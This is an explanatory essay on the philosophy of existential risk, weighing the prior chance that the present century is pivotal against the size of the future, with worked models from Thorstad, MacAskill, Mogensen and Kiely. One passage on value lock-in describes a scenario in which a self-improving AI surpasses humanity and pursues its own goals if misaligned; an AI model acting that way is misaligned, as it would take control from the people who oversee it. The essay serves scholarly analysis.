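# How the Chance of Living at a Pivotal Time Trades Off Against the Size of the Future

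## The dilemma and the ideas it rests on

Some philosophers hold that people alive now could do more to shape the long-run future than almost anyone else who will ever live, because they could help prevent an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. This requires the future to be large, since otherwise a catastrophe would destroy little value. It also requires people alive now to be unusually well placed to affect that future. These two requirements are in tension. The larger the future, the more people it contains, and the less likely it seems, before anyone looks at the particulars, that its course depends on the few alive today. If the risk of catastrophe is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long. The present generation would then be a substantial share of everyone who will ever live, but much less would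 depend on what it does.

### Two histories

Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that ten billion people live in each century from now on.

In one history the danger persists, and humanity ends after four centuries. Forty billion people live from now on, a quarter of them in this century. If one of those centuries has far more power over the rest than the others do, we should not be surprised that it is this one. But preventing a catastrophe in this century gains only the remaining three centuries, or thirty billion lives. That is an enormous number by ordinary standards, but tiny beside what some writers on existential risk have in mind. Four centuries is also roughly what a pessimist should expect. David Thorstad calculates in *High risk, low reward* that with a constant per-century risk of 20% (the probability of catastrophe in a given century, if none has happened before), the future is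 worth only four centuries like the present one.

In the other history the danger passes, and humanity lasts a million centuries. This is long but not extravagant, since the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) estimates in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the Earth will stay habitable for around a billion years, which is ten times as long. Ten thousand trillion people live from this point on, one in a million of them in this century. The stakes, meaning the difference in value between the futures that follow success and failure, are more than 300,000 times as large as in the short history. But if one century out of the million decides the fate of all the others, the prior chance that it is ours is one in a million, compared with one in four in the short history.

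The contrast shrinks but remains when past people are also counted. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, supposes that the people living through the present dangerous period are the most important in history. If humanity dies out then, they make up nearly 10% of everyone who ever lived. If humanity survives for billions of years, they are probably in the top 0.01% by importance.

### Parfit's hinge and MacAskill's measure

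The idea that the present is special in this way owes much to Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher whose work made the ethics of future populations a serious field. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that science and technology are giving people the power to transform their surroundings and themselves. If humanity acts wisely for a few centuries, he argued, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. He went further in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. If there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, which he thought fairly likely, then only humans can start a civilisation that fills the galaxy, and this may be the critical period in the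 history of the universe, one in which "we could blow it." As MacAskill remarks, Parfit simply asserted the claim in print while discussing other things.

MacAskill turned Parfit's claim into one that can be assessed. In his version, people alive today are among the most influential who will ever exist, out of an astronomical number. "Among the most influential" could mean among the top million; he thinks the exact cutoff matters little. This is bolder than Parfit's claim because it concerns people alive now rather than the next few centuries as a whole. MacAskill chose it because he wanted to know whether someone who cares about the long-run future should spend resources now or save them for later. For that decision, it makes little difference whether the best moment is a century or a thousand years away.

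His measure of influence is the expected good from directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has the same expected value as saving a thousand lives for certain. The word "directly" excludes investment. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. If investing counted, earlier people would nearly always have more influence, since they could pass on a larger sum to whoever had better opportunities, and the measure would not help us decide when to spend.

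Under this definition, influence depends on what a person *can* do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to talk him out of politics, but did not take it. That person was still highly influential. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, but had no way of knowing this, was not highly influential, because an opportunity that nobody can recognise does not help anyone turn resources into good outcomes. For the same reason, the measure applies to people as well as to times. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may live in the most important century of all and have no access to anything important in it.

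Suppose someone has a 60% chance of finding the right use for a resource, which does 1 unit of good if used correctly and none otherwise. They can expect to do 0.6 units of good with it. A successor with an 80% chance can expect to do 0.8, so the first person should pass the resource on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units. Later generations could therefore have worse opportunities than ours and still be more influential, because they understand more. For the dilemma, being pivotal means being among the few people or times that can *knowingly* change the long-run future most per unit of effort.

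Two parts of the measure are unclear. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022), a reply to MacAskill, points out that he wants us to use our own probabilities when we judge how much good past people could have done, yet also treats their ignorance as reducing that amount. Mogensen suggests asking what they would have chosen, by their own judgment, had they tried to do the most good, and then valuing that choice by ours. He has more trouble with the line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting impartial altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a society's lasting values as direct spending. If investment included every use of resources for the sake of the distant future, all work on the long-run future would be investment, and there would be no direct spending to compare it with. This seems to me a real problem for work on movements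 and institutions, and a smaller one for efforts to stop a particular catastrophe in one's own lifetime.

Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's version of the claim includes the vast future as a fact. Anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity will survive for a very long time, and so would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. Parfit considered the period a hinge because survival was in doubt. MacAskill partly grants this: he thinks Parfit would have endorsed only the conditional claim that *if* civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while taking the risk of early extinction quite seriously. The choice matters because the chance of being pivotal can be very different when the future is certain to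 be long than when it is long only on average.

### Two reasons to think the present is pivotal

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that might lead someone to the hinge claim. One is the time of perils, a phrase he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the means to destroy itself, and engineered pathogens may soon give it another. Within a few centuries, either people become wise enough to manage their technology, or they settle other planets so that no single disaster can reach everyone.

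The time of perils view requires that risk is high now, that people can reduce it, and that it later falls and stays down. If the risk will be even higher in some later century, that century may be more important. If it stays high indefinitely, the long future disappears, along with most of the stakes, as in the four-century history above. Whether the risk will fall and stay down depends on centuries that nobody has yet seen. MacAskill notes that a danger nobody could reduce would interest historians but would not help anyone decide how to act.

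The second view, called value lock-in, is that a coming technology, chiefly advanced AI, will let some agents fix their values for the whole future. MacAskill associates it most closely with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In their account, people build an AI system that can improve its own intelligence, each improvement makes the next one easier, and within perhaps days or weeks the system surpasses all of humanity combined. It can then use the resources of the accessible universe for any purpose. Human values shape everything afterwards if its makers have aligned it with them, and otherwise its own goals do. Either way, almost everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens within a few decades or a century, and on this view we are living in roughly that period.

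The time of perils and lock-in views overlap in practice. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) develops the time of perils at length, puts existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it from misaligned superintelligence. But the two views answer the dilemma differently. The time of perils makes the present important because humanity might not survive it, whereas lock-in would make it important because later generations could no longer change course, even if humanity were flourishing.

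MacAskill has since moved somewhat towards the second view. His interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours includes a segment headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he argues it is fairly likely that events in our lifetimes will allow people to have lasting effects on the course of the future. His summary of the paper for the research group Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists ways this might happen, including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a global concentration of power, and the first immortal beings. He adds that he is not very confident any of it will happen.

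### One's own place in history

To judge how surprising it would be to find yourself at such a moment, you start from a prior, the probability you give a claim before counting the specific evidence about it. MacAskill takes his prior from a rule that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. If *m* of the *n* people in the group have some property, your prior probability of having it is *m/n*. MacAskill's example is being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so for a Scot who knows nothing else the prior is 100 in 5.4 million, or 1 in 54,000.

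The same rule applies if we replace "funny" with "influential" and the people of Scotland with all the people still to come. The division then gives priors as small as one in a million trillion if humanity settles even a little of the galaxy. The rule takes the size of the population as an input, so it gives the chance of being pivotal in a future of a certain length but not how long the future will be. Many who accept it also debate a companion rule, the self-indication assumption, under which one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they contain.

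A tiny prior does not settle the matter, since evidence can overturn it. The strength of evidence is its Bayes factor, *K*: how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. One multiplies the odds by it:

odds after the evidence = *K* × odds before.

(A footnote in MacAskill's chapter mistakenly defines the Bayes factor as the odds after the evidence. His calculations follow the standard meaning.)

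Suppose a Scot wins a comedy prize, and one of the hundred funniest Scots is 1,000 times more likely to win it than anyone else in Scotland. Her odds of being in that hundred rise from about 1 in 54,000 to about 1 in 54, which is still a probability under 2%. A factor of 1,000 is very strong evidence by ordinary standards. MacAskill reports that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of around 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. Anyone who believes that this century is pivotal in a vast future therefore has to explain either why the evidence is so much stronger than that, or why the prior should not be so low.

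Even a low probability, though, may be enough to act on. The expected value of trying to prevent catastrophe depends on both the chance that we are pivotal and how much is at stake if we are. A longer future lowers that chance and raises the stakes, so we need to know how their product changes.

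## How lasting high risk shrinks what is at stake

The stakes in this century depend on how long humanity would last if it survived the century, and therefore on the risk in later centuries. Some writers treat the future as so large that even the slightest reduction in existential risk would justify almost any sacrifice. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that fairly small reductions have "enormous expected value". He calculates that lowering the risk by "a mere one-millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives.

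Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the arithmetic behind this figure. Bostrom supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and that each lives for a hundred years. That gives 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, therefore saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. By that standard, Bostrom's reduction in risk would be worth up to $500 billion.

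The multiplication assumes that averting a catastrophe secures the whole billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks how much reducing the risk is worth if the danger returns every century.

### A future at constant risk

Thorstad starts from a model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, *r*. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens.

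A century counts only if humanity gets through it. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − *r*, the chance of getting through the first two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% this comes to the four centuries mentioned earlier. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The risk falls from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

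*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain from removing a tenth of the risk does not depend on how high the risk is. At 20%, it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.1 of a century. At 0.1%, it raises the chance of survival by a hundredth of a percentage point, but survival is worth a thousand centuries, so the gain is again 0.1 of a century. Riley Harris explains in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, that high risk means the future is probably short, while low risk leaves little danger to remove.

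Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the gain cannot exceed *v*. Making this century perfectly safe would add, in expectation, one century of human life. If ten billion people live in a century, lowering this century's risk by a trillionth of its present level is worth a hundredth of a life. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may well be worth more.

One century is still worth a great deal. With the same ten billion people, removing a tenth of the risk is worth a billion lives, and Thorstad doesn't deny that this could justify a large effort. He accepts that some work on existential risk may be justified by its benefits to people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. He disputes the claim that such work is *astronomically* valuable, and so outweighs work on problems like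 poverty by many orders of magnitude.

Cutting risk from 20% to 10% may be harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so reductions could instead be compared in percentage points. That comparison is even less favorable to the pessimist. An action that lowers this century's risk by a fixed amount *d* gains *dv*/*r*, so removing a tenth of a percentage point gains 0.005 of a century when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 0.2%.

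Neither measure gives the amount of risk that a given effort would remove. If a million dollars removes the same share of any risk, the level of risk doesn't affect the case for spending it. If it removes the same number of percentage points, the case is stronger when risk is low. High risk strengthens the case only if the same money removes a larger *share* of a large risk than of a small one. This could be true if, for example, the first precautions against a neglected danger are cheap, and Thorstad concedes in a footnote to *Three mistakes* that low risks may be harder to reduce. The model therefore shows that pessimists can't justify action by the size of the risk alone, though it doesn't show that they have less reason to act.

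### When later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may contain more people living longer and better lives. We can handle any pattern of growth in the same way, provided the action affects only this century's risk. The chance of getting through this century multiplies the value of everything afterwards, and the action raises that chance from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*. The gain is therefore *fr*/(1 − *r*) times the value the whole future had before the action.

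Suppose that value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*², and removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*/*r*. Removing a tenth of the risk gains half the present century's value at *r* = 20% and 100 times its value at *r* = 0.1%. With this growth, most of the value lies in later centuries, which humanity probably won't reach if the risk stays high.

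Thorstad also considers cases where the value of each century grows with the square or the cube of time. The table shows the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as the present one.

| Value of the *n*th century | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% | *r* = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *n* | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
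| *n*² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| *n*³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Faster growth raises every figure, but it raises the figures for low risk far more. The gain at a risk of 0.2% is 100 times the gain at 20% under linear growth, about 11,000 times under quadratic growth and more than a million times under cubic growth. Thorstad remarks in *High risk, low reward* that many people in this debate may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". Those who want more spent on existential risk insist that the danger is great, and those who want less insist that it is small, but if the risk is constant, a greater danger makes reducing it less valuable.

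The cubic row describes a civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed, so its volume grows with the cube of time. Even a pessimist gains 60 centuries in this case, which seems more than modest. Thorstad doubts that this growth will happen. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and cubic growth would also require people to keep setting out in every direction for many centuries. They would have to begin soon, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries.

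Thorstad shows how much the pace of expansion matters with a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which people start settling the stars after a thousand years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on raising the chance that humanity survives those thousand years with spending it on a certain gain of 10,000 years of healthy life. Raising the chance of survival is better if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad then supposes that each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone moves on, which slows the expansion to five light years per millennium. Raising the chance of survival is then better only if the later risk is below about 0.15% a century.

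If the value of a century grows by a constant percentage, and fast enough to offset the chance of extinction, the expected value of the future is infinite even at the pessimist's level of risk. At a risk of 20% a century, this takes growth of only 25% a century, or about 0.22% a year. But nothing can grow like that for ever. Thorstad calculates that if income per person rose by 2.1% a year from today's $12,000 or so, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Slower growth would only take longer to reach such an absurd figure. Value also need not rise in proportion to wealth. Thorstad sees no reason to conclude that Elon Musk's life goes a million times better than his own, even though Musk is over a million times richer.

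A fast rise that eventually stops is harder to dismiss. Thorstad reports an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives per century, a billion times their estimate of ten billion for Earth. Suppose that humanity needed ten centuries to fill the solar system, at a constant risk of 20% per century. It would have an 11% chance of getting that far and could then expect about four centuries at full size, so the expected number of lives is still more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would add about 10¹⁷ expected lives, as many as ten million centuries like ours would contain. Lasting high risk therefore rules out astronomical stakes only if most of the value would take a long time to arrive.

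Thorstad's best answer is that the number of people a place could support is a poor guide to how many will live there. Earth could already support more people than it does, yet birth rates have fallen almost everywhere. If fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, as in a projection he cites from Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing threatens humanity's survival. I would not put much weight on a birth rate extended over thousands of years, and Thorstad himself notes that populations of digital minds, if anyone creates them, might grow much closer to the limit. Still, the projection shows that removing threats to humanity's survival would not guarantee a large number of future people.

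### Lowering the risk in every century

In the model with constant value, removing *all* risk for the next *N* centuries gains only *N* centuries, because the risk then returns to its old level. A treaty or an institution might protect people long after its founders have died, but the gain would be astronomical only if the protection lasted for an astronomical time.

Suppose that it lasts for ever, so that an action taken today removes a fraction *f* of the risk in every century to come. The gain is then

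(*v*/*r*) × *f*/(1 − *f*).

Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, lengthens the future from 4 centuries to about 4.6, a gain of five-ninths of a century. Even cutting it permanently by nine-tenths adds only 45 centuries. If the risk starts at 0.1%, permanently cutting it by a tenth adds 111 centuries.

As *f* approaches 1, the gain increases without limit, so ending all risk permanently would have infinite value. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do this. If some risk remains, the gain depends mainly on how low the risk gets, as Harris observes. Bringing it permanently down to 0.1% gains 995 centuries from a start of 20%, and 900 from a start of 1%. These gains are nearly equal, but a pessimist who starts at 20% has to cut the risk by a factor of 200, while an optimist who starts at 1% has to cut it only by a factor of ten. Thorstad thinks that a pessimist's best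 hope of astronomical stakes is the time of perils view, which holds that the danger will soon pass.

### One century's risk and a billion years of it

How we should read Bostrom's hundred million lives depends on whether the risk that falls by one millionth of a percentage point is the per-century risk or the cumulative risk, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens at some point over the whole period. Over *N* centuries at a constant risk *r* per century, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*, so even a small *r* produces a high cumulative risk if *N* is large enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues against Thorstad but includes an example that illustrates his point well: with a risk of 0.001% in every thousand years, humanity has a chance of less than 0.005% of lasting a billion years.

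In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's figure makes sense only for cumulative risk. To gain 10⁻⁸ of all the lives in a billion years, people have to add 10⁻⁸ to the chance of surviving all ten million centuries. If risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long requires a per-century risk of about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, but his formula yields 1.8.) If the risk starts at 20% per century, people would have to lower it about 100,000-fold and keep it that low.

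No generation can do that by itself. Thorstad describes the task as a coordination problem between generations, in which each bears the full burden of its precautions, gets only a tiny part of the benefit, and has little power over what later generations do. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per generation, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it.

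The present generation can more plausibly lower the risk in its own century. If it lowers that risk by 10⁻⁸ and later risk stays at 20% per century, it gains 10⁻⁸ of an expected five centuries. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, that is 50 lives, compared with the hundred million he calculated. If later risk stays at 0.1% instead, the gain is 10,000 lives.

Nearly all of this collapse comes from the assumption that high risk continues. Suppose instead that, if humanity survives this century, it has a 1% chance of lasting the full billion years. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then gain at least a million lives, without changing the risk in any other century. Thorstad is right that a tiny change in cumulative risk can correspond to an enormous change in per-century risk, but this is a serious objection to Bostrom only if later risk is also high.

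Other dangers also reduce the value of removing a particular one. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 for each year of life gained. They left out everything else that might destroy humanity. Thorstad finds that if the total risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because something else would probably destroy humanity before most of those years were lived. If the programme lowers biological risk in this century alone, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000 at that level of total risk, and still $1,800 to $5,000 if the total risk is only 1% a century.

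Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best work in global health. The comparison weakens the claim that biosecurity is vastly better than other charity, but it weakens the case for biosecurity as public policy less, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

### How confident can anyone be that risk stays high?

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a published critique of Thorstad, draws on a remark by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead thinks it is overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years, because we know so little, including about what people will do to protect themselves. If he is right, the case for reducing existential risk need not rest on tiny probabilities.

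This is a strong reply to anyone who takes the constant-risk model as a forecast. At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving ten million centuries is one in a number with more than 969,000 digits. No argument about the dangers of technology could justify being that confident that humanity won't last that long. But the reply doesn't undermine the model as an account of what follows *if* the risk stays high.

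Thorstad answers that pessimists need an argument for expecting safety later. They think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will probably be more powerful still, so their own reasoning suggests that the risk could rise. They also can't just assign a few per cent to a safe future and multiply by the stakes, because anyone can do the same for any number of other claims with enormous stakes. Critics of Pascal's wager make this point by imagining rival gods who reward different beliefs. But the claim that humanity may learn to protect itself is much less arbitrary than an invented god. The expected gain is proportional to the probability one gives that claim, so it is far larger if the probability is one in ten than if it is one in a million.

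*Extinction risk and longtermism* also argues that, even if risk is constant, it may be far lower than Thorstad supposes. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggests that the 0.1% annual risk he attributes to fellow economist Nicholas Stern is at least ten times too high. Suppose that 0.1% and 0.01% are equally credible. In the constant-risk model, the future is worth about 9.5 centuries at the higher risk and 99.5 at the lower, for an average of 54.5. A single constant risk of about 0.018% a year would give the same value. That is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%, because the lower-risk possibility contributes most of the expected value.

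However, a larger expected future does not always mean a larger gain from reducing risk. Suppose someone gives equal probability to a constant risk of 20% per century and a constant risk of 0.1%. The future is worth 4 centuries in the first case and 999 in the second, or about 500 on average. Yet removing a tenth of this century's risk gains 0.1 of a century in both cases, so the expected gain is also 0.1. Multiplying the average reduction in risk, about one percentage point, by the average value of survival, about 500 centuries, would give 5 centuries, which is fifty times too much. This calculation wrongly treats risk and stakes as independent, when the future is most valuable in the case where there is least risk to remove. Thorstad makes the same objection to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk and the number of future lives separately.

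The result is different for an action that lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points in either case. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points gains 0.0005 of a century if the risk is certainly 20%, but 0.05 of a century if there is an even chance that it is only 0.1%. Uncertainty about the level of constant risk makes the action a hundred times more valuable.

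## The chance of being most influential when the length of the future is uncertain

The prior chance that this century is the most influential is one in four if humanity lasts four more centuries, and one in a million if it lasts a million more. Nobody knows how long humanity will last, so the prior has to combine the chances for many possible lengths into one number. MacAskill's first attempt made a mistake that put this number far too low. The correction is simple, but he and his critics disagree about how much it matters.

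### MacAskill's two calculations

MacAskill makes the first calculation in a 2019 draft that Mogensen quotes. He supposes that civilisation could last at most a trillion years, until the last stars form, and gives it a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. A trillion years is ten billion centuries, and 0.01% of ten billion is a million, so this possibility alone adds a million centuries to the expected length of the future. He concludes that the prior for this century being the most influential is one in a million. He then allows that very late centuries are poor candidates, because few people come after them. Counting only the first tenth of the future raises the prior to one in 100,000.

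In the later version, MacAskill counts people instead of centuries. With a billion people per century, Earth would have 10,000 trillion inhabitants over the billion years it stays habitable. The Milky Way has a hundred billion stars, and if people settled 0.1% of them as densely as Earth, there would be a trillion trillion people to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would be one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about ten million.

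A claim with a tiny prior can still be believable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who sees the cards laid out can be confident of their order. But if the cards came out in perfect sequence, suit by suit, the more likely explanation would be that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is "fishy" in this way, because people who believe it may have reasoned badly. Present events are easier to notice than future ones, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to think it likely. He cites Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

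How strong this suspicion should be depends on the prior. In 2019 MacAskill guessed that at least one of the past hundred centuries gave its inhabitants seemingly strong evidence that they lived at the hinge of history. If so, such evidence has a Bayes factor of at most about 100. It would raise a prior of one in 100,000 to only one in 1,000, but a prior of one in ten to 92%.

### The average of 1/N

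William Kiely, who took part in the online discussion of the 2019 draft, noticed that MacAskill had treated the average of the future's possible lengths as if it were certain. Mogensen credits Kiely with the point and derives the correct prior from the self-sampling assumption. His derivation is about people, but the same reasoning applies to centuries.

Let *N* be the number of centuries that remain, including this one. If *N* is known to equal *n*, the chance that this century is the most influential is 1/*n*. If *N* is uncertain, we have to work out this chance for each possible length and then average the results, giving each length its probability as a weight:

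Pr(this century is the most influential) = Σ (1/*n*) × Pr(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*).

When the length of the future, *N*, is uncertain, the prior should be E(1/*N*), where E is the expected value, or average. MacAskill had mistakenly used 1/E(*N*), one over the average length. The two are equal only when the length is certain. Otherwise E(1/*N*) is larger, so the mistake makes the prior too low.

It can make the prior lower by an enormous factor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that humanity lasts a million centuries. The average length is about 900,000 centuries, so 1/E(*N*) is about one in 900,000. But the average of 1/*N* is

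10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000,000,

or just over 10%. The long future accounts for almost all of the average length, while the short future accounts for almost all of the average of 1/*N*. Mogensen notes that the two formulas differ most when short and long futures both have a substantial probability, and he thinks that anyone who lives at Parfit's hinge is in roughly this position.

Kiely showed that MacAskill's figure was too low. If humanity dies out this century, no later century can be more influential, so the chance that this century is the most influential of those remaining must be at least as high as the chance that it is the last. Someone who puts the risk of extinction this century at 10% cannot consistently put the chance that this century is the most influential at one in 100,000. Kiely tried a model with a 10% risk of extinction in the first century and no further risk until humanity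 ends in the thousandth. In that model the correct prior is 10.09%, while MacAskill's method gives 0.11%, or 1.1% after his tenfold allowance for late centuries.

Kiely also added up the priors. One century has to be the most influential, so, leaving ties aside, the priors for all possible centuries should sum to 100%. The draft allows for up to ten billion centuries, and its calculation would give each of them a prior of one in a million, so the priors would sum to 10,000, or 1,000,000%.

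Averaging 1/*N* over the possible lengths of the future gives priors that sum to 100% across all centuries. The *k*th century can be the most influential only if humanity lasts at least *k* centuries, so its prior is the sum of Pr(*N* = *n*)/*n* over all lengths *n* from *k* upwards. A future of *n* centuries contributes Pr(*N* = *n*)/*n* to each of its centuries, or Pr(*N* = *n*) in total, and these totals sum to 100% over all possible lengths.

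Under MacAskill's assumptions, the longest future has little effect on the prior. A 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts ten billion centuries adds only 10⁻¹⁴ to the average of 1/*N*. The rest of the average depends on when civilisation ends in the other 99.99% of cases, which he did not specify in his calculation.

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This possibility alone gives a prior of about 1 in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

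One in 77,000 is still small, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But much of the low probability comes from comparing people alive today with one another. Someone with money or expertise who wants to use it to protect the long-run future already has strong evidence that they are not typical of their generation. It is far harder to find evidence that someone is more influential than everyone in the next billion years.

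### When one over the average is correct

MacAskill's original formula, 1/E(*N*), gives the right chance for someone who accepts the self-indication assumption, as MacAskill does, and doesn't yet know which of the remaining centuries they live in, provided every century has the same population. The assumption then gives a future of *n* centuries *n* times the weight, which exactly offsets the 1/*n* chance of being in its most influential century.

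However, people alive today know that they live in the first of the remaining centuries. Every possible future has one first century, so this knowledge removes the extra weight that long futures had gained. If the first century is no more likely than any other to be the most influential, the chance returns to E(1/*N*). MacAskill therefore can't restore his original figure by appealing to the self-indication assumption.

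### Which people belong in the comparison

Mogensen considers whether MacAskill could recover a low prior by including past people. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000, however soon humanity dies out. But someone deciding whether to spend resources now or save them cannot give them to people in the past, so the influence of past people matters for this decision only as evidence about future people. MacAskill also believes that people today have more influence than anyone before them, so he can hardly use the past to argue that they don't.

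If the purpose is to decide when to spend, distant generations might not belong in the comparison either. MacAskill considers the suggestion that only the next thousand years matter, because nobody can count on passing resources on for longer than that. With only ten centuries to compare, this century has at least a one in ten chance of being the most influential. MacAskill agrees that this claim is much more plausible, but still thinks it unlikely that people today have the best opportunities of the whole millennium. He also argues that the main reasons for thinking the present is special, such as humanity's confinement to one planet and unusually fast economic growth, would apply about equally to any time in the next few centuries.

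The narrower comparison is useful for someone choosing between spending and saving. It is less useful for judging the lock-in view, which MacAskill has in mind when he insists on comparing the present with the whole future.

### Constant risk

If the per-century risk is constant, the average of 1/*N* has a simple formula. Humanity dies out in the *n*th century with probability *r*(1 − *r*)^(*n*−1), so

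E(1/*N*) = Σ *r*(1 − *r*)^(*n*−1)/*n* = *r* ln(1/*r*)/(1 − *r*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The average length, E(*N*), is 1/*r*. (At a risk of 20% this is five centuries, where the earlier calculation gave four, because *N* includes the century in which humanity dies out.) MacAskill's method would therefore give a prior of *r*.

| Per-century risk | Average length in centuries | 1/E(*N*) | E(1/*N*) |
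|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| one in six | 6 | 17% | 36% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| one in a million | 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0014% |

Ord estimates that the risk this century is one in six, although he does not expect it to stay that high. The figure for a 1% risk matches the result of another model that Kiely built, in which the risk is 1% per century for up to a thousand centuries.

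If the risk is constant and known, the dilemma remains and MacAskill's mistake is fairly small, because the correction only multiplies the chance by ln(1/*r*)/(1 − *r*). This factor is about 2 for a risk *r* of one in six, 7 for 0.1% and 14 for one in a million.

The gap between the average of 1/*N* and 1/E(*N*) becomes large when the risk is constant but unknown. Suppose the risk could be anything from one in a billion per century to near certainty, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The average length of the future is then about 48 million centuries, so 1/E(*N*) is one in 48 million, while the average of 1/*N* is about 8%. The higher figure comes from the possibility that every century is dangerous and humanity will soon be gone. It doesn't depend on assuming that the present is special, because the risk is the same in every century.

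### MacAskill's reply

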